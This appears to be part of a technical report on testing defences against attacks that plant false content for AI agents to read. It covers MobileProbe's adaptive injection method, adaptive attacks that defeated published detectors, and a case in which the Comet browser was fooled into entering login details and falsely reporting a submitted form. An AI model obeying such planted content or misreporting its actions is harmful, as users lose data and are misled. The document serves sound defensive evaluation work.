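An attack success rate can be low even if the detector never raises an alarm. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks and 20 succeed, for a success rate of 20%. The other 80 may have failed because the agent never opened the falsified page in 15 runs, got stuck on its own task in 25, and ignored the false content in 40.

*Don't Click That* (2026) tested agents on deceptive web interfaces. One agent with an added defence fell for the deception in 1.5% of tasks, completed 60.5%, and failed the remaining 38% or so for other reasons. Some of those other failures may have ended the run before the agent could be deceived, and a more capable agent would get further.

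Task completion can also mislead by rising during an attack. On screens from commercial apps, Hu and colleagues found that the share of runs in which the agent settled on an option rose from 42.0% to 72.4% under attack. The agent picked the attacker's option in 45.8% of runs. Agents explored and checked less and committed sooner, so a dashboard tracking only completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

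The tester can separate these outcomes by logging whether the falsified content reached the model, what the detector reported, and what the agent then did. The detection rate should count only observations that reached the detector. Running every attack again with the detector off shows which attacks would have failed without it.

### Base rates

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 steps a day, and attackers falsify what the agent sees in 10 of them. The company's detector catches 90% of falsified steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

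The detector catches 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 steps, or about 1,000. The security team therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1 in 100 of which are real. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 34 hours of work every day.

Suppose the company adds a second check of the same quality and sends an alert only when both flag the same step. If their errors are independent, both checks flag $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 8$ of the attacks and $99{,}990 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 10$ harmless steps. The team gets 18 alerts a day, 8 of them real, and can review them in about 36 minutes, but it misses roughly one more attack a day than with a single check.

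This gain depends entirely on the models making independent errors. Two models that read the same screenshot will often wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate page and miss the same convincing forgery.

| Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks must agree | 8 | 10 | About 45% |
| Second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8 or 9 | 500 | Under 2% |
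| Second check always repeats the first one's verdict | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the company pays for two checks but detects no more than it would with one. Sending an alert when either check fires wouldn't help, because both miss the same attack.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. For a payment, one check could read the real button's label from the browser, and another could compare the account number with past invoices. A tester can run two checks on harmless cases to measure how often they raise false alarms together. If each flags 1% of the cases, independent checks should both flag about one case in 10,000, so a much higher rate means they share a weakness.

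### How MobileProbe adapts its attacks

*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that older mobile tests plant false content at a fixed place, although different agents take different routes through the same task. An agent that happens to avoid the page then scores as safe. MobileProbe, a system from November 2026, addresses this problem.

MobileProbe works in four steps:

1. It runs the agent on an ordinary task with no attack and records every screen the agent visits.
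2. It picks out screens where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as a message or a product review.
3. It scores each of these for how closely it relates to the attacker's goal, how consequential the agent's next action is, and how open the agent's reasoning seems to influence. The highest-scoring screen becomes the place for the attack.
4. It drafts several versions of the false content, discards the implausible ones, tries the rest on the live agent and rewrites them according to how the agent reacted. Each task allows up to 15 live trials.

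The test has 83 attacks across 12 apps. In 44, the false content is text inside a legitimate app, and in the other 39 it is a fake dialog inside an app the attacker has altered and republished. The attackers' goals are split almost evenly among leaking data, making unauthorised changes and stopping the user's task.

The agents missed the planted content in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks when a human expert chose its location in advance, and in 3.6% to 6.0% when MobileProbe chose it. Jin and colleagues then compared ways of writing the content, using the locations MobileProbe chose for all of them. PAIR and Genesis are earlier automated attack methods that they adapted to phones.

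| Source of the false content | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates from older test sets | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| One request to a language model | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Adapted Genesis | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.4% |
| Adapted PAIR | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks about five times as resistant as the small GUI-Owl model when tested with the old templates, but the two have the same score when tested with MobileProbe. Most of the difference comes from rewriting after failed attempts, since removing that step cut MobileProbe's success rate on Gemini from 85.1% to 28.5%.

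The scoring probably exaggerates some of these successes. When planted text is meant to stop the user's task, any failure to complete the task counts as a success, but the three agents already failed 43% to 74% of tasks with no attack. A click on the fake dialog's accept button also counts as a success, whatever would have happened next. But many attacks with other goals left no visible trace for the user. On tasks the agent could normally do, it still finished the task after 46.4% to 68.1% of these successful attacks.

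Jin and colleagues tested agents but report no test of a detector. To evaluate one, a tester would run MobileProbe with the detector on and give the rewriting step the result of each attempt, including whether the detector stopped it.

### What current test sets leave out

MobileProbe excludes three kinds of attack by design: windows drawn over other apps, because they need a special permission; notifications, because they are brief; and apps that imitate another app's name or icon. It therefore leaves out the fake WeChat login and parts of Action Rebinding.

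Xu's DesktopTOCTOU-Bench tests timing attacks with 50 scenarios in which the screen changes before the agent's action arrives. In one group, the agent means to upload a public report, but the file selection changes to a sensitive document. The benchmark scores the attack's success separately from the share of actions a defence intercepts, so it measures the defence directly.

| Test set | False view it creates | What it scores |
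|---|---|---|
| MobileProbe | Planted text and fake dialogs in phone apps | Exposure, attack success, whether the user's task still finishes |
| DIBench | Altered titles and images in lists of options | The agent's choice, compared with the correct one and the attacker's |
| *Don't Click That* | Deceptive elements on news, booking, shopping and software pages | Deception, separately from task success |
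| DesktopTOCTOU-Bench | Desktop screens that change before the action | Attack success and interceptions |
| *WAInjectBench* | Malicious text and images for web agents | Detection and false alarms |

None of these five appears to include cloaking, tools that return false figures, or false claims that only an outside record could expose. They also seem to lack forged records inside tool replies, but the agent data injection benchmark includes those. POTEMKIN can serve as a harness for testing false search results. To test cloaking, a tester can build a small site that sends altered prices to agents and correct ones to ordinary browsers.

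Subtle versions of an attack need a separate score, even when a test set covers the right kind of attack. Hu and colleagues found that detection fell sharply for less conspicuous changes, and that cleaning up the image sometimes made the attack more successful.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Developers can tune a detector to catch the attacks in a public test set because those attacks existed before the detector did. Sometimes they do this unintentionally, when the training data contains similar examples. A real attacker comes after the detector is built and can keep changing an attack until it works.

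*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is probably the strongest published test of defences against such attackers. The researchers attacked each of 12 published defences with automated search, trained attack models or people. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

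Four of the 12 were detectors. An automated search with access to the detector's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine business notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged legitimate ones. Combining detectors didn't solve the problem. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

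An outside attacker usually can't see a detector's score, so some of these rates are worse than a company should expect in practice. The study dates from 2025 and covers jailbreaks and instruction injection. It gives no rate for false data, but a text detector for forged records would have the same basic weakness.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the method, so an attack success rate means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker had. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

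Test results also depend on the attacker's ability. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 cooperating agents search for injections that would make a model call an unrelated tool. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on any of three smaller Gemini models and had 150 queries. When the attackers also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when they had the full 320 queries. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the result doesn't measure how well detectors work. It does show that a perfect score against weaker attackers can go out of date as attackers improve.

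### A scam page that learned from the browser

An agent that explains its suspicions can help an attacker improve the attack. *AgenticBlabbering*, a report by the security vendor Guardio that The Hacker News covered in March 2026, describes an experiment with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researchers intercepted traffic between their own copy of the browser and Perplexity's servers, which included the agent's running comments on what looked suspicious. They built a deliberately crude refund scam. Each time Comet refused, a second AI program rewrote the page to remove whatever Comet had flagged.

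The Comet browser rejected three versions of the scam. On the fourth, it entered the user's login details and reported that it had submitted a refund form, although no form existed. The process took less than four minutes. Guardio, which sells security products, published the report. It covers one scam and one browser and gives no success rate over repeated runs.

Guardio recommends that agents stop without saying why. That would slow an attacker down, but the user needs a reason to decide whether to continue, and an attacker who installs the same browser can read any reason it shows. It is safer to rely on checks that still work when the attacker knows the rule, such as comparing a button's stated label with its real one.

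A little evidence suggests that fixed rules outside the model better resist this sort of refinement. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe tested Progent, which restricts the values in tool calls, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success rate of instruction injection from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically against Progent did no better, at 2.6%. They used one hand-made attack template and no automated search, so they call the result consistent with their hypothesis rather than proof of it. The test didn't include agent data injection, which Progent only partly blocked.

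A test should give its attacker the feedback a real attacker would have, including the agent's comments and whether the action went through. It should report the attacker's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The tester should also keep some attacks private so that the vendor can't prepare for them.

### Which checks to run first

A check is worth running on a step if the loss it prevents outweighs its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the step is falsified, $d$ the detection rate, $L$ the loss a successful attack would cause, $c$ the cost of running the check, $f$ the false alarm rate and $F$ the cost of handling a false alarm. The condition is

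$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,F.$$

Suppose the detector from the base-rate example, with $p = 0.0001$, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, costs a tenth of a cent to run, and each false alarm costs 50 cents of somebody's time. The right side is then about 0.6 cents, so the check pays only where an attack could cost more than about $67. A simple rule that catches half of the attacks, costs almost nothing to run and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 steps pays wherever an attack could cost more than about $1. These prices are invented, but they show why a simple rule can be worth running on every step even when a detector that catches more attacks isn't.

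| When | Checks |
|---|---|
| Every step | Save the observation and the action. Confirm which app or site is in front. Compare the stated label with the real one. Match tool results to logged calls. Apply provenance rules to recipients and account numbers. |
| When outside content supplies a value the agent will act on | Compare the agent's text with the visible page. Fetch a second copy to look for cloaking. Run a text filter or guard model. |
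| Before a payment, deletion, installation or message to a new recipient | Check the claim against an independent source. Ask the user, showing facts that come from the software. |
| Immediately before the click | Read the target, the price and the recipient again. |
| After the action | Compare the result with the expected one, and stop if they differ. |

Strict data flow tracking, which cost CaMeL more than half of its completed tasks, suits the third row better than the first.

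Where to run a detector should depend on the chance of attack as well as the possible loss. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily steps are payments and half of the 10 attacks target them. If the same 90% detector ran only on payments, it would produce 4 or 5 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so nearly a third of its alerts would be real. It would miss the five attacks on other steps, which the simpler rules would have to catch.

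A new check should start by logging its verdicts without blocking anything. Almost every step in normal work is harmless, so almost every alarm in that log will be false, and the team can see the real rate before the check interrupts anyone. If the team can review 20 false alarms a day and its fleet takes 100,000 steps a day, all the checks together can raise false alarms on at most 0.02% of steps. Showing with 95% confidence that one check stays below that rate takes about 15,000 harmless steps without an alarm, which this fleet would complete in under four hours. The team should repeat the measurement whenever the agent's model changes, since a new model may click in different places, call different tools and take longer to respond.
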